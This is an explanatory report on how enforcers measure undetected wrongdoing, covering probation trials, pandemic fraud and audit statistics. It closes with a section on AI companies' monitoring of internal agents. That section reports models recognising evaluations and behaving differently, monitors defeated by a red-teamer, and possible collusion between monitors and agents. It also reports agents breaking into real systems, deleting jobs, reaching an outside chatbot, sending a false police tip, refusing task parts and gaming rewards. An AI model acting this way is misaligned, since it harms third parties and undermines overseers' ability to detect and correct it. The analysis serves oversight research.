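The trials may have counted missed appointments differently, so the rows are best read within each trial. The researchers concluded that HOPE had not reduced reoffending in the four states, and a separate trial in Delaware had the same result. Hawken and Kleiman had estimated that HOPE saved over $6,000 per participant per year in prison costs and cost about $1,400. But Cowell, Barnosky and colleagues followed 625 people from the four states for 24 months in *Economic Evaluation of the HOPE Demonstration Field Experiment* and found that the HOPE group cost the justice system more than the control group.

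*Outcome Findings From the HOPE Demonstration Field Experiment* (2016) rates the execution in the four states as very good to excellent, which counts against poor execution as an explanation. Execution was an obvious concern because Hawken and Kleiman had warned that HOPE needs close cooperation between judges, officers, police and jails, and that Hawaii's probation officers were unusually well trained.

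The researchers stress that HOPE's results depend on what ordinary probation is like. If officers elsewhere already responded to most violations, HOPE had little swamping to reduce. The arrest figures only weakly support this explanation, since people on ordinary probation were arrested at about the same rate in the four states (44%) as in Hawaii (47%), though the two populations may have differed in other ways.

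HOPE did reduce missed appointments everywhere. A quick and certain penalty seems to make people follow the rule that officers are checking, while arrests for new crimes depend on many other things. Neither trial tested Kleiman and Kilmer's full argument. HOPE added tests, hearings and treatment, so capacity was not constant. Randomly assigning individuals also can't show whether a whole population has tipped from one state to the other.

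### Unemployment benefits in the pandemic

In spring 2020, new US unemployment claims jumped from just over 200,000 a week to more than six million. State agencies handle these claims, and government witnesses later told the House Ways and Means Committee that outdated systems and weak online security had left the program open to fraud.

When someone claims unemployment benefits, the state normally asks their last employer whether the claim is true. The employer has a reason to object if it is false, because its taxes can rise when former workers collect benefits. But Congress wanted to help self-employed people too, who have no employer to object to a false claim. It let them certify their own eligibility, and for most of 2020 they did not have to send documents proving that they had worked. Congress also encouraged states to drop the usual unpaid first week, so that people who had just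 lost their income would get money sooner.

*Unemployment Insurance* (2023), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, estimates that fraud made up $100 billion to $135 billion, or 11% to 15%, of all unemployment benefits paid between April 2020 and May 2023. GAO examined a sample of payments, compared them with other federal records and extrapolated. Earlier that year it had estimated over $60 billion by applying the low end of a fraud rate measured only for the regular unemployment program. According to Government Executive's *Pandemic unemployment fraud as high as $135B, watchdog says* (2023), the Labor Department objected that the new estimate was probably too high but did not dispute that fraud was rampant at the outset.

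By May 2023 the states had reported $5.3 billion of fraud, around a twentieth of GAO's estimate, and recovered $1.2 billion. Later figures are a little better. The Washington Times (2025) reported that an inspector general's audit found states had recovered 4% of the stolen money. A congressman put the share at 5% the following year. In August 2025 the U.S. Department of Labor announced the return to Maryland of about $520 million that a financial institution had frozen. Other institutions apparently struggled to give money back. The Washington Times (2026) reports complaints that nobody in government answered the phone, and that institutions feared liability if they froze an account.

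Prosecutors were overwhelmed too. The Labor Department's investigations had led to just over 1,200 indictments or initial charges by January 2023, and investigators were opening more than 100 new cases a week. If the average false claim took $10,000 (an assumption, for scale), $100 billion in fraud would amount to ten million claims. Even if each defendant had filed 100 of them, the charges would cover only about 1.2%. GAO counts at least 3,205 people charged across all pandemic relief programs by 31 March 2025. The time limit for prosecuting the earliest unemployment fraud was set to expire that same week, and a year later the Labor Department's inspector general was still asking Congress to extend it.

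The case for paying quickly is stronger than the size of the loss suggests. GAO's percentages imply total payments of about $900 billion, of which at least $765 billion was not fraudulent. Delaying all payments to prevent fraud would have left millions of people without money for rent or food during a lockdown.

This justifies paying the first few weeks with little checking, but benefits continue weekly, so a state could have paid a new claimant at once and confirmed the person's identity before the fifth payment. Comparing claims with death records, or with claims in other states, would have delayed payment only to the people who matched. Some of the weaknesses were also older than the emergency. By September 2023, the Labor Department had not fully carried out 16 of the 26 recommendations GAO had made since 2018 for improving the system.

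### Whether violators act independently

An enforcer's risk of being swamped depends less on how many people violate on average than on whether they do it at the same time. Suppose each of the 100 people in the example has a 10% chance of violating in any month, for private reasons. On average ten do, and the authority can punish all of them. If they decide independently, the standard deviation is

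√(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3,

and more than 20 people would violate in the same month only about once a century.

Now suppose that everyone hears the same rumour, one month in ten, that the authority is too busy to punish anyone. The average is still ten violators a month, but it now consists of nine months with none and one month with 100. The rumour is false when it starts and true once people act on it. Even a weak link between people's decisions matters. If ρ is the correlation between any two people, the standard deviation becomes

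√(100 × 0.1 × 0.9 × (1 + 99ρ)).

If the correlation ρ between people's decisions to break the rules is only 0.05, the standard deviation of the monthly number of violators rises from 3 to 7.3. A month with 21 violators is then only 1.5 standard deviations above the average. One such month can be enough to sustain widespread violations, because everyone then has a reason to keep breaking the rules.

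People who break the rules at the same time are most often linked by shared information. Once somebody posts a method that works, thousands of people who have never met can use it in the same week. In an organised group, a single decision can produce many violations. RealClearInvestigations' *Waste of the Day* (2026) repeats a 2021 NBC News report in which federal law enforcement officials said that half of all stolen pandemic aid went to criminals abroad. Nobody can have known the exact share, but a group overseas can file thousands of claims under stolen names, and putting it first in the order of punishment achieves little if the police can't reach it.

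An organised group can also break a rule together without anyone having to go first. If a violation benefits people only when at least 21 commit it together, the first few in a looser crowd face certain punishment, so the crowd may never form. A group that starts with 50 members acting on the same day is already above that threshold.

People who use the same software can all break a rule at once without intending to. If a popular tax program has a bug, everyone who uses it files a return with the same mistake, and the tax office receives a year's worth of honest errors in one month. Copies of one AI model may likewise all make the same choice in the same situation.

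Such links can also help the enforcer. If thousands of false claims pay into one bank account, freezing that account stops them all. A software company can correct every customer's next return with one update. But people who have only heard the same rumour have no shared account to freeze, so the authority has to persuade them, a few at a time, that the rumour is wrong.

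## How the rate of wrongdoing is estimated

Records of known cases understate wrongdoing because they contain only what somebody noticed. For example, US states reported $5.3 billion of fraud in pandemic unemployment benefits, while GAO estimated at least $100 billion.

### What the records leave out

The rate of wrongdoing that an institution observes is

observed rate = true rate × share detected.

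Suppose an insurer receives a million claims, 1% of them are false, and its staff detect 5% of the false ones. They find 500 of the 10,000 false claims, so the recorded rate of false claims is 0.05%. If a full investigation takes ten hours, a manager who trusts that rate will budget 5,000 hours, or two to three full-time jobs. Investigating all the false claims would take 100,000 hours, or about fifty full-time jobs.

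The insurer cannot detect the mistake from its records. An observed rate of 0.05% could mean that 0.1% of claims were false and the insurer caught 50% of them, or that 5% were false and it caught 1%. Trends are just as ambiguous. If the insurer dismisses half its investigators and the share of false claims it catches falls from 5% to 2.5%, recorded fraud will halve, and the manager may conclude that the cuts did no harm. Recorded fraud also falls when cheats get better at hiding it.

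Sparrow (2009), in *Criminal Prosecution as a Deterrent to Health Care Fraud*, told a US Senate subcommittee that credit card companies considered fraud losses of 0.1% of transactions acceptable. Estimates of fraud losses in health care ran from 3% to 14%, yet the industry spent only about 0.1% of its payouts on controlling fraud. Sparrow thought that serious control might cost ten or twenty times as much. No government would approve such an increase without a reliable measurement of the losses, he argued, and until there was one, people would guess high or low according to their interests.

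### What it means to find nothing

An inspector who examines n random cases and finds no violations can't conclude that there are none. If the true rate is r and the inspector recognises every violation, the chance of finding nothing is (1 − r)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives, for a large sample,

r ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If an inspector finds no violations in 10,000 cases, the rule of three puts the violation rate below 0.03% (3 divided by 10,000) with 95% confidence. At any higher rate, the inspector would have found at least one violation more than 95% of the time. This limit still allows up to 300 violations in a million cases.

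If the inspector can recognise only a share s of violations, the chance of finding nothing rises to (1 − rs)^n, and the bound becomes

3/(ns).

| Share of violations the inspector can recognise | Upper bound after finding none in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.03% |
| 50% | 0.06% |
| 10% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 3% |

In the bottom row, a million cases could contain 30,000 violations. To lower that bound from 3% to 0.03%, the inspector would have to examine a million cases instead of 10,000. A better check usually takes less time overall. If the weak check takes two hours per case and a check that recognises every violation takes twenty, the better check reaches 0.03% in 200,000 hours and the weak one in two million.

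The inspector needs separate evidence for s, the share of wrongdoing an inspection would recognise, because a result of zero is possible at any value of s. The Danish official who compared refund forms could have read 10,000 of them without discovering that any of the applicants owned no shares. AI companies that report no severe cases among the transcripts they examined also need to show what share of such cases they would have recognised.

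The bound applies only to the cases from which the inspector drew the sample. Finding no wrongdoing in a sample of January's small claims does not bound the rate among large claims or among February's claims.

### Three official measures

US agencies have tried three ways of estimating wrongdoing that don't rely only on their own case records. The methods differ most in how they deal with violations that examiners can't see.

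| Method | Evidence | Adjustment for what examiners miss |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare's review of sampled claims | Records that providers send in | None |
| Random tax audits | Audits of individual taxpayers | Estimated from the audit data |
| GAO's simulation of federal fraud | Cases and allegations from 12 agencies | Assumed from the amount of detected fraud |

Medicare's reviewers take a random sample of paid claims, ask the providers for the medical records, and check whether each payment met the rules. CMS's *Fiscal Year 2025 Improper Payments Fact Sheet* (2026) puts improper payments in traditional Medicare at 6.55%, or $28.83 billion, down from 7.66% the year before. CMS says this rate "is not a measure of fraud".

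The improper payment rate can overstate or understate fraud. For most improper payments across CMS's programs, the reviewer had too little documentation to tell whether the payment was right. The rate therefore includes payments to doctors who treated their patients but kept poor notes, and it misses payments to cheats who invented both the treatment and the notes.

The first studies, which the health department's inspector general ran from 1996 to 2002, had the same weakness. Sparrow likens them to insurers' routine reviews after payment. The first study found overpayments of 14%, or $23 billion, and later ones found 6% to 7%. The Clinton administration took the drop as evidence that it had halved the problem, but better paperwork from honest doctors or cheats would also have lowered the rate.

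GAO pointed out in 2000 that the method relied on the assumption that every record described a real service. The inspector general kept the method so that results would be comparable from year to year, but this meant the estimates continued to miss invented treatments.

CMS's other ways of looking for fraud don't fill the gap. GAO's *Medicare*, published in November 2026, found that CMS's process for managing fraud risks does not assess how likely each risk is or how much damage it could do. One neglected risk was that medical equipment suppliers could get around the screening required before they can bill Medicare.

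### Correcting for what auditors miss

Tax auditors have more power to establish facts than Medicare's reviewers do, but the IRS still assumes they miss a lot when they audit a random sample of taxpayers for research. According to GAO, the IRS's statistical correction for this raises its estimate of tax lost through individuals' underreporting from $145 billion to $278 billion a year, on average for tax years 2014 to 2016. The auditors had found only about 52% of the corrected total.

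The correction relies on differences between auditors. If some auditors regularly find more unreported income than others on similar returns, the IRS can infer roughly how much the others missed. This works less well for income that even the best auditors can't find. A National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, as summarized by the training company Western CPE, estimated that the top 1% of households failed to report 21% of their income. Six of those 21 percentage points involved strategies too sophisticated for the random audits to detect.

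GAO's *Tax Gap* faults the IRS for not examining the causes of this undetected underreporting. The causes matter because training would help if auditors were overlooking evidence in front of them, but the IRS would need new sources of information if the evidence were hidden abroad.

Underreporting also includes honest mistakes. GAO's *Tax Fraud* (September 2026) estimates the deliberate part at $116 billion to $304 billion a year, or about 2% to 6% of all federal tax owed. The estimate combines IRS fraud cases, potential fraud within the unpaid tax, and income that people hide from the government altogether.

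### The dispute over $521 billion

GAO's *Fraud Risk Management* (2024) estimates that total direct federal losses to fraud, excluding lost revenue, are $233 billion to $521 billion a year, based on data from fiscal years 2018 to 2022. This equals 3% to 7% of average federal obligations, the sums the government commits to pay.

GAO had estimated unemployment fraud by examining a sample of payments, but it judged sampling unworkable for the whole government. Instead, it asked the inspectors general of 12 agencies, which account for about 90% of federal obligations, for their fraud cases, investigations and allegations. It then ran a Monte Carlo simulation with 1,000 runs. In each run, a computer randomly drew a number of frauds for each agency and a loss for each fraud from plausible ranges, then added up the losses. GAO published the range that contained the middle 90% of the totals.

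Agencies had no dollar figures for many cases of suspected fraud, so GAO derived them from the average loss in better-established cases, usually with a lower range for weaker evidence. It also assumed that up to half of the allegations nobody had fully investigated involved no loss, because some would be false alarms. It adjusted the settings when intermediate results conflicted with known facts, such as the more than $5 billion that the government won or negotiated in health care fraud cases in 2021.

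There were no data on undetected fraud. GAO's main assumption was that undetected frauds are as numerous as the potential frauds already detected, but smaller on average. This implies that about half of frauds, by number, are detected. If inspectors general heard of only one fraud in twenty, there would be 19 undetected frauds for each detected one.

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) rejected GAO's estimate. The Center Square's *White House says $521 billion annual federal fraud estimate ‘not plausible’* quotes a letter from OMB's deputy director, Jason Miller, who warned of "misleading generalizations that have no factual connection to specific federal programs". OMB also objected that GAO had used a simulation when it could have analysed losses program by program, and that GAO itself had reported that the data were poor.

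To support its doubts about GAO's range, OMB set aside spending that it considered to carry little or no fraud risk, such as interest on the national debt. It then calculated the fraud rate that the remaining programs would need for the overall rate to reach the top of the range. That rate looked far too high. If a third of spending had no fraud, for example, a 7% overall rate would require a 10.5% rate in the rest.

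GAO replied that OMB had no evidence for exempting so much spending, and that the top of the range describes years like those of the pandemic, when risks were unusually high. It also pointed out that its inputs were real cases from federal agencies and that OMB's own guidance recommends Monte Carlo methods for uncertain quantities. GAO added that nobody should apply its percentages to individual programs.

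That last reply doesn't fully answer OMB, because if some programs lose almost nothing, others must lose more than the average to reach the same total. But OMB had not measured fraud in the programs it set aside, and the confirmed cases it preferred to use are only a small part of all fraud.

GAO's checks give limited support to its estimate of undetected fraud. GAO tried 12 models and got broadly similar totals, but every model's estimate of undetected fraud was derived in some way from detected fraud. GAO also compared its range with outside estimates. The UK government put its losses at 0.5% to 5% of spending, but that range includes error as well as fraud. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' figure of 5% of revenue is based on fraud examiners' opinions, a method that GAO warns can be biased.

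The published range therefore shows how much the total could vary if GAO's assumptions are roughly right. GAO acknowledges that the true figure could fall outside this range, and that this risk is greatest for undetected fraud. The estimate is good evidence that confirmed cases are a small fraction of the losses, but weak evidence about whether the total is nearer $200 billion or $600 billion.

The fraud estimate is also easy to misread next to the official figures for payment errors. Agencies identified $186 billion of improper payments in fiscal 2025 (GAO, 2026), which is less than the low end of the fraud range. Fraud can exceed the total for errors because the error figures cover only some programs and are not designed to find fraud.

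The official position has since changed without better data. Rowland reports in *OMB says fraud losses 'in the hundreds of billions' annually* that OMB under the Trump administration now puts annual losses in that range. The government has not fully carried out any of GAO's three recommendations for improving fraud data and estimates, and GAO has no plans to update its estimate.

### Planting known violations

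An institution can directly measure the share of violations it detects by planting some and counting how many its staff catch. If they catch 80% of the planted violations and also find 40 real ones, the total number of real violations is probably about 50. This estimate holds only if the planted violations are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

Airports run such seeded tests because security officers study X-ray images for hours and almost never see a bomb. In threat image projection, software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the officer presses a button to report it, the computer reveals that it was a test. If the officer lets the bag through, the computer records a miss and alerts the officer at once.

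The planted images may also keep officers alert. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for objects in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. An airport that measured its officers' miss rate during a week of frequent tests and then stopped testing could therefore expect the rate to rise.

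Threat image projection tests only whether an officer recognises a picture. Covert testers try to carry banned items through the whole checkpoint, including the body scanner and the pat-down. In 2015 ABC News reported that testers from the US Department of Homeland Security had succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts, or 96%. That rate is a better guide to what a strategic actor could do than to the share of passengers' weapons that officers miss. Most people who forget they are carrying a pocketknife make no effort to hide it.

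Staff who know about a test can spoil it. In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that, from August 2003 to May 2004, security staff at San Francisco airport had tracked covert testers and warned screeners before the testers arrived. Results from those months therefore couldn't show how the checkpoints performed on an ordinary day.

Medical laboratories have a similar problem even when nobody cheats. A testing organisation sends them proficiency samples whose contents it knows and checks their answers. US rules require laboratories to handle these like patients' samples, but staff can usually tell they are tests and may take extra care. In *Comparison of laboratory performance with blind and mail-distributed proficiency testing samples*, LaMotte, Guerrant and colleagues (1977) found that laboratories did better on samples they knew to be tests than on blind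 ones.

In *Crisis in Drug Testing* (1985), Hansen, Caudill and Boone describe a blind test of 13 laboratories. They sent prepared urine samples through methadone clinics so that the samples looked like those of ordinary patients. The laboratories missed between 11% and 94% of the samples that contained barbiturates, and between 0% and 100% of those that contained cocaine.

Suppose staff catch a share s of ordinary violations and a higher share a when they recognise a test, and they recognise a share t of the tests. The measured detection share is then

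ta + (1 − t)s.

If reviewers normally catch 30% of violations but catch 95% when they suspect a test, and they recognise half the tests, their measured catch rate will be 62.5%. A manager who uses that figure and finds no violations in 10,000 real cases will conclude that the rate of wrongdoing is below about 0.05%, when the correct bound is 0.1%.

Tests can be disguised, though it takes work. The Houston Forensic Science Center, which analyses evidence for the police, prepares false cases with realistic packaging and paperwork. From 2015 to 2018 it submitted 973 disguised samples. Analysts completed 901 and identified only 51 as tests. Because they spotted so few, any extra care they took on suspected tests could hardly have changed the overall result.

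It is a problem if staff can tell which cases are tests. Suspicion does no harm if they suspect every case equally, because they then take the same care with all of them.

### Why a correct estimate can expire

People under inspection can also recognise a test. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides in normal driving. The laboratories had measured the exhaust correctly, but their results didn't show what the cars emitted on the road.

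AI developers face the same difficulty. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI models increasingly detect when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour. Standard evaluations recently failed to distinguish models in normal use from models that researchers had trained to misbehave. A low rate of bad behaviour in such an evaluation is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere.

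An estimate can also expire when nobody is hiding anything, because the rewards have changed. Suppose an insurer checks 2% of claims, and a clinic caught cheating loses $50,000. By the deterrence condition, a false claim pays on average only if it brings in more than

0.02 × 50,000/0.98 ≈ $1,020.

Clinics that care only about money will submit honest claims for $1,000 treatments, so even a perfect investigation of a random sample will find no fraud. If the insurer begins to cover a $10,000 treatment under the same rules, each of those clinics will have a reason to cheat. The insurer therefore can't use their honest record on small claims to estimate the rate of fraud on large ones.

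A low estimate may also tempt a manager to cut the checks, as in Tsebelis's cycle. If the insurer halves its checking rate to 1%, false claims above about $505 are profitable, which now includes those for the $1,000 treatments. GAO similarly warns against using its federal estimate as a forecast, because emergency spending, new kinds of fraud and better or worse controls could all change future losses.

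Year-round random sampling on unannounced dates will catch changes in the rate of wrongdoing sooner than a study every few years. With 300 full investigations a month, finding no violations puts that month's rate below 1% if investigators recognise every violation, or below 2% if they recognise half. An insurer that starts to cover a more expensive treatment should sample those claims separately from the first month, because a general sample could easily miss a few of them among thousands of small claims.

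## AI agents, automated monitors and the few transcripts people read

AI companies run large numbers of agents on their own systems to write code, run experiments and help build the next models. Anthropic had about 30,000 working at any one time in August 2026. OpenAI reported in November that its research organisation used 5.7 working days of agent effort for every day of human work. Pistillo and colleagues collected these figures for Apollo Research, which studies the risks of AI agents. Nobody can read everything that so many agents do, so the companies have other AI models read it first.

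### From 100,000 flags to 50 transcripts

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to find out why a program has become slow. The agent spends several hours reading files, changing code and running commands, and its transcript records everything it saw, wrote and did. Soon after it finishes, another AI model, the monitor, reads the transcript and flags it if, say, the agent used a password unrelated to the task. Other software then discards flags that look like false alarms and summarises the rest, and people read a few of the remaining transcripts. Companies call this offline monitoring because the monitor reads about each action only after the agent takes it.

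At Anthropic, monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues take these numbers from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* and the August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026). They infer a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week on the company's most-used internal platform alone, because monitors flag one or two in every thousand. People therefore read at most about one transcript in a million. If each took an hour to read (an assumption for scale), the weekly reading would be little more than one full-time job.

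OpenAI's published figures are older and cover only coding work. IT Brief Australia reports that the company monitored tens of millions of transcripts over five months. About 1,000 set off moderate-severity alerts and went to its safety and security teams. None reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming, where a model secretly works towards its own aims. Many of the 1,000 came from staff deliberately testing the system.

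OpenAI's escalations averaged about 46 a week over five months, close to Anthropic's 50. The two companies define their categories differently, so the similarity may be a coincidence. But both numbers are about what a small team can read, and a company can set its threshold for human review to suit the size of its team.

### What has to go right

For a person to learn of a harmful act, a monitor has to cover the transcript, the monitor has to flag it, the flag has to survive the filter, and the reviewer has to recognise the problem. If those steps succeed with probabilities c, m, f and h, and fail independently, the detection probability for one act is

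c × m × f × h.

If each step succeeded 90% of the time, people would learn of about 66% of harmful acts. If the filter kept only half of the genuine flags, that figure would drop to 36%.

Filtering is the hardest step because it discards 1,999 of every 2,000 flags. If 20 of each week's 100,000 flags marked something serious, a filter that chose 50 flags at random would show reviewers one of the 20 about every two years, while a perfect ranking would show them all 20 every week. How the software picks transcripts therefore matters much more than how many of them people read.

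Little public evidence exists on this point. Companies test their monitors with synthetic transcripts that contain harmful actions a misaligned AI might take. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* points out that Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but not how often the flags get through the later filters to a person. Outsiders therefore have an estimate of m in the formula, but not of f.

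Anthropic has not tested its summaries and human reviewers extensively, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work. Pistillo and colleagues propose testing the whole oversight chain with planted cases, as airports test their screeners. OpenAI's monitor did flag every case that employees had independently reported, and it found others. That is reassuring, but employees report what they happen to notice, so the result shows little about harm that is hard to see. The absence of any top-severity case also shows little about such harm.

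Anthropic also monitors its training environments, the practice tasks from which a model learns, because a model that can cheat on them may learn to cheat elsewhere. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that human reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The company is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

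Reviewers may also rely too much on AI. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent had been covertly assigned to favour. They don't say how often people would have chosen it anyway, so the size of the effect is unclear. Still, Anthropic's reviewers start from cases that AI has selected and summarised, and a bad summary could mislead them in the same way.

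METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested the monitors from inside the company. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says that a researcher standing in for an AI model defeated them with modest effort. However, METR thinks current models would find this very hard because monitors would notice the planning.

### Transcripts that no monitor read

The companies can reply that a comparison with spot checks is unfair. An inspector who read one transcript in a million at random would almost never find a rare violation. But when a monitor checks every transcript and people read only the ones it flags, the chance of finding a violation depends on how well the monitor picks them out.

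That reply is sound for the traffic that monitors cover. Pistillo and colleagues note that companies report nearly complete coverage, but Anthropic's claim applies only to its most-used platform and OpenAI's only to "most" of the settings in which its models run. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's report, describes Anthropic's monitoring that summer. One monitor read all the output it could from common agent tools, but not the instructions that had led to it. A second monitor read both instructions and output, but for only 25% of the consequential actions of common coding agents and 0.2% of most other internal work with tools. So Anthropic was filtering some of its traffic and sampling the rest.

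According to the same commentary, all the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating happened in the traffic where the monitor checked only a 0.2% sample of transcripts. Anthropic admits that it mostly reviewed evaluations, the tests it runs on its models, by sampling transcripts afterwards. It has since extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of agents.

In another case, Anthropic neither logged nor monitored an employee's use of AI. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, also unmonitored, and one of them deleted many other jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to check this against. It has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the incident, though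 in August its offline monitoring still did not cover some employees and some sensitive computers.

The largest gap involved people rather than agents. Anthropic normally runs software that blocks requests for help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that this software did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where about 50,000 contractors rated and tested its models. The setting that switched off the blocking also switched off the record of flags, so those platforms produced no flags for eleven months, and a manager who looked only at the number of flags would have seen nothing wrong.

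Anthropic later had a Claude model read every message people had sent in those 133 million exchanges, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Most came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate tests, and staff read the remaining 62. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, but says the discovery makes it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about.

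Searches after the event can also miss incidents. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff discovered the set in August while collecting material for METR.

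Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. It covered far more transcripts than people could have read, and it is better evidence than a small sample. Finding the same four incidents is weaker evidence that the search works, because a method that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time.

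### Minutes, days and months

Pistillo and colleagues divide the time it takes to deal with a harmful act into three parts: from the act to the flag, from the flag to a person's review, and from the review to a remedy. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed in September, almost all the delay came in the third part. An agent found a way to reach an outside chatbot. The monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but the company did not stop the run for another 2.5 hours.

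Other problems took much longer to detect. Webull, an investment site, reports that Claude agents at Anthropic refused parts of a task and that nobody noticed until a manual review three days later. During a test in July 2026, another Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026) reports that the police system marked the tip as spam, and that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

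| Event | Delay |
|---|---|
| OpenAI agent reaches an outside chatbot | 15 minutes to the flag, nearly 3 hours to the stop |
| Claude agents refuse parts of a task | 3 days |
| Claude sends a false tip to the police | 2 months |
| Claude breaks into a real system during a test | about 7 months |
| Contractor platforms run without biological filters | 11 months |

The table includes only cases that companies chose or had to disclose, so it can't show a typical delay. Anthropic reports that its ordinary reviews almost always happen within a week of the transcript, and within a few days when a model is new. The long delays in the table come mostly from work that monitors covered poorly or not at all. More reviewers would not have shortened those delays, because the reviewers had nothing in their queue.

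### 5,000 flags at once

Pistillo and colleagues worry about the opposite problem, a queue that suddenly fills. If an incident produces 5,000 flags and people can read 50 transcripts a week, then clearing the backlog takes

5,000/50 = 100 weeks.

Meanwhile, the agents could keep causing damage and triggering more flags. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that governments treat a growing delay as a warning, since it may be the first sign visible outside a company that its reviewers can't keep up.

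The 5,000 flags in the example would create a backlog only if most of them were serious enough to pass the filter. Anthropic's monitors already produce that many about every eight hours, and the filter discards nearly all of them. If it discarded the new flags at the same rate, two or three would reach a person. If most of them passed, reviewers would know within days that something was badly wrong, because a single transcript can be enough to reveal an incident, but they would need the other 4,999 to establish how far it had spread.

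A company also has options that a tribunal lacks. The figure of 50 a week is for normal times, and Pistillo and colleagues accept that reviewers could speed up in an emergency. At an hour per transcript, 125 people could read 5,000 in one working week. In spring 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, so it can find that many people, though engineers from other teams would lack the reviewers' experience. AI could also group the flags by cause.

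Above all, a company can stop the agents. Anthropic did something similar with its training environments. By spring it was producing them faster than it could vet them, and a person had to decide what to do with each flagged environment. In April it stopped all changes to the environments for about a month, rebuilt the review process, and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems. It put those back only after staff had fixed them.

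Unlike a court, which can't refuse new cases for a month while it catches up, a company can pause its agents. But pausing is expensive for a company whose agents write more than 90% of its code, and more so if its competitors keep theirs running. Managers will be reluctant to pause agents based on a few ambiguous transcripts, so the time from first review to a decision may become the longest part of the delay, as it was in OpenAI's case.

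### Thousands of copies

Thousands of AI agents may be copies of one or two models, without the differences in temperament, honesty and interests found among thousands of employees. Whatever leads one copy to misbehave in some situation is present in every copy of that model, so many can fail at once, as taxpayers who use the same faulty software can.

Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, suggest that the rate of unauthorised actions by AI models depends strongly on circumstances. In late July 2026 the institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models, with internet access and without the usual safeguards. In ten of the runs, or about one in twelve, a model acted without authorisation against real targets. Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, took 17 of the 19 separate actions. By contrast, Anthropic found four break-ins among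 481 million transcripts, or about one in 120 million.

The two rates measure different things, and the institute chose an unusually tempting situation, so the low rate is a poor guide to the high one. If the same situation arises in a company's ordinary work, for instance because a new tool gives every agent access it didn't have before, the rate could jump in a day, and reading more transcripts from the quieter months would not have helped anyone predict it.

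Anthropic's own four incidents also had a common cause. One outside company had built all the tests. In each case the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left Claude connected. Anyone who counted these as four independent failures would misjudge both how likely a fifth was and how to prevent it.

Monitors raise the same problem because they are often closely related to the agents they read. Two monitors that each miss 10% of harmful acts will together miss only 1% if their errors are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same acts. A company can reduce this overlap by using different models as monitors, though models trained in similar ways may still miss the same acts. Pistillo and colleagues also mention that monitors might cooperate with the agents they oversee.

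The similarity between copies also makes some failures easier to correct, since one change to the training or the tools can fix every copy once somebody has recognised the first case.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* rates the company's safeguards as "likely" to prevent a catastrophe from flaws that are already known or appear only in certain situations, but only "somewhat likely" to prevent one from an unknown flaw that runs through all of a model's behaviour. For the unknown flaw, the report relies more on the claim that such a flaw is very unlikely to exist.

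### When one act does most of the harm

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, introduced a distinction in *Low-stakes alignment* (2021) that helps determine when reading transcripts afterwards is enough. A situation is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of an AI's decisions. They care about its average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. In a high-stakes situation, a few decisions can do unacceptable harm before anyone has time to respond.

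If a company's agents carry out a million tasks a week and 0.1% of those tasks introduce a fault that costs $100 to repair, the faults cost $100,000 a week. If reviewers need four weeks to notice the pattern and retrain the model, the company loses $400,000, which a large firm can bear. The company doesn't need to find every fault, because a few examples are enough to correct the behaviour that causes them.

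Now suppose that one task in those four weeks destroys something worth $1 billion. The average no longer helps the company, because one act accounts for nearly all the harm. A monitor that recognises 99% of harmful acts will probably flag this one, but only after the damage is done. Like the clinic with one large false bill, the agent needs to succeed only once, and here even catching it may not undo the gain or the loss.

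Whether an act is low-stakes depends partly on how quickly the company notices it. In February 2026 Anthropic saw signs that a model in training was gaming its rewards, and went back to a version from three days earlier. If staff had noticed only after that model had helped to train its successor, they would have had far more to undo. Pistillo and colleagues fear a cycle in which a misaligned agent influences the training or testing of the next model, which then does the same to the one after it.

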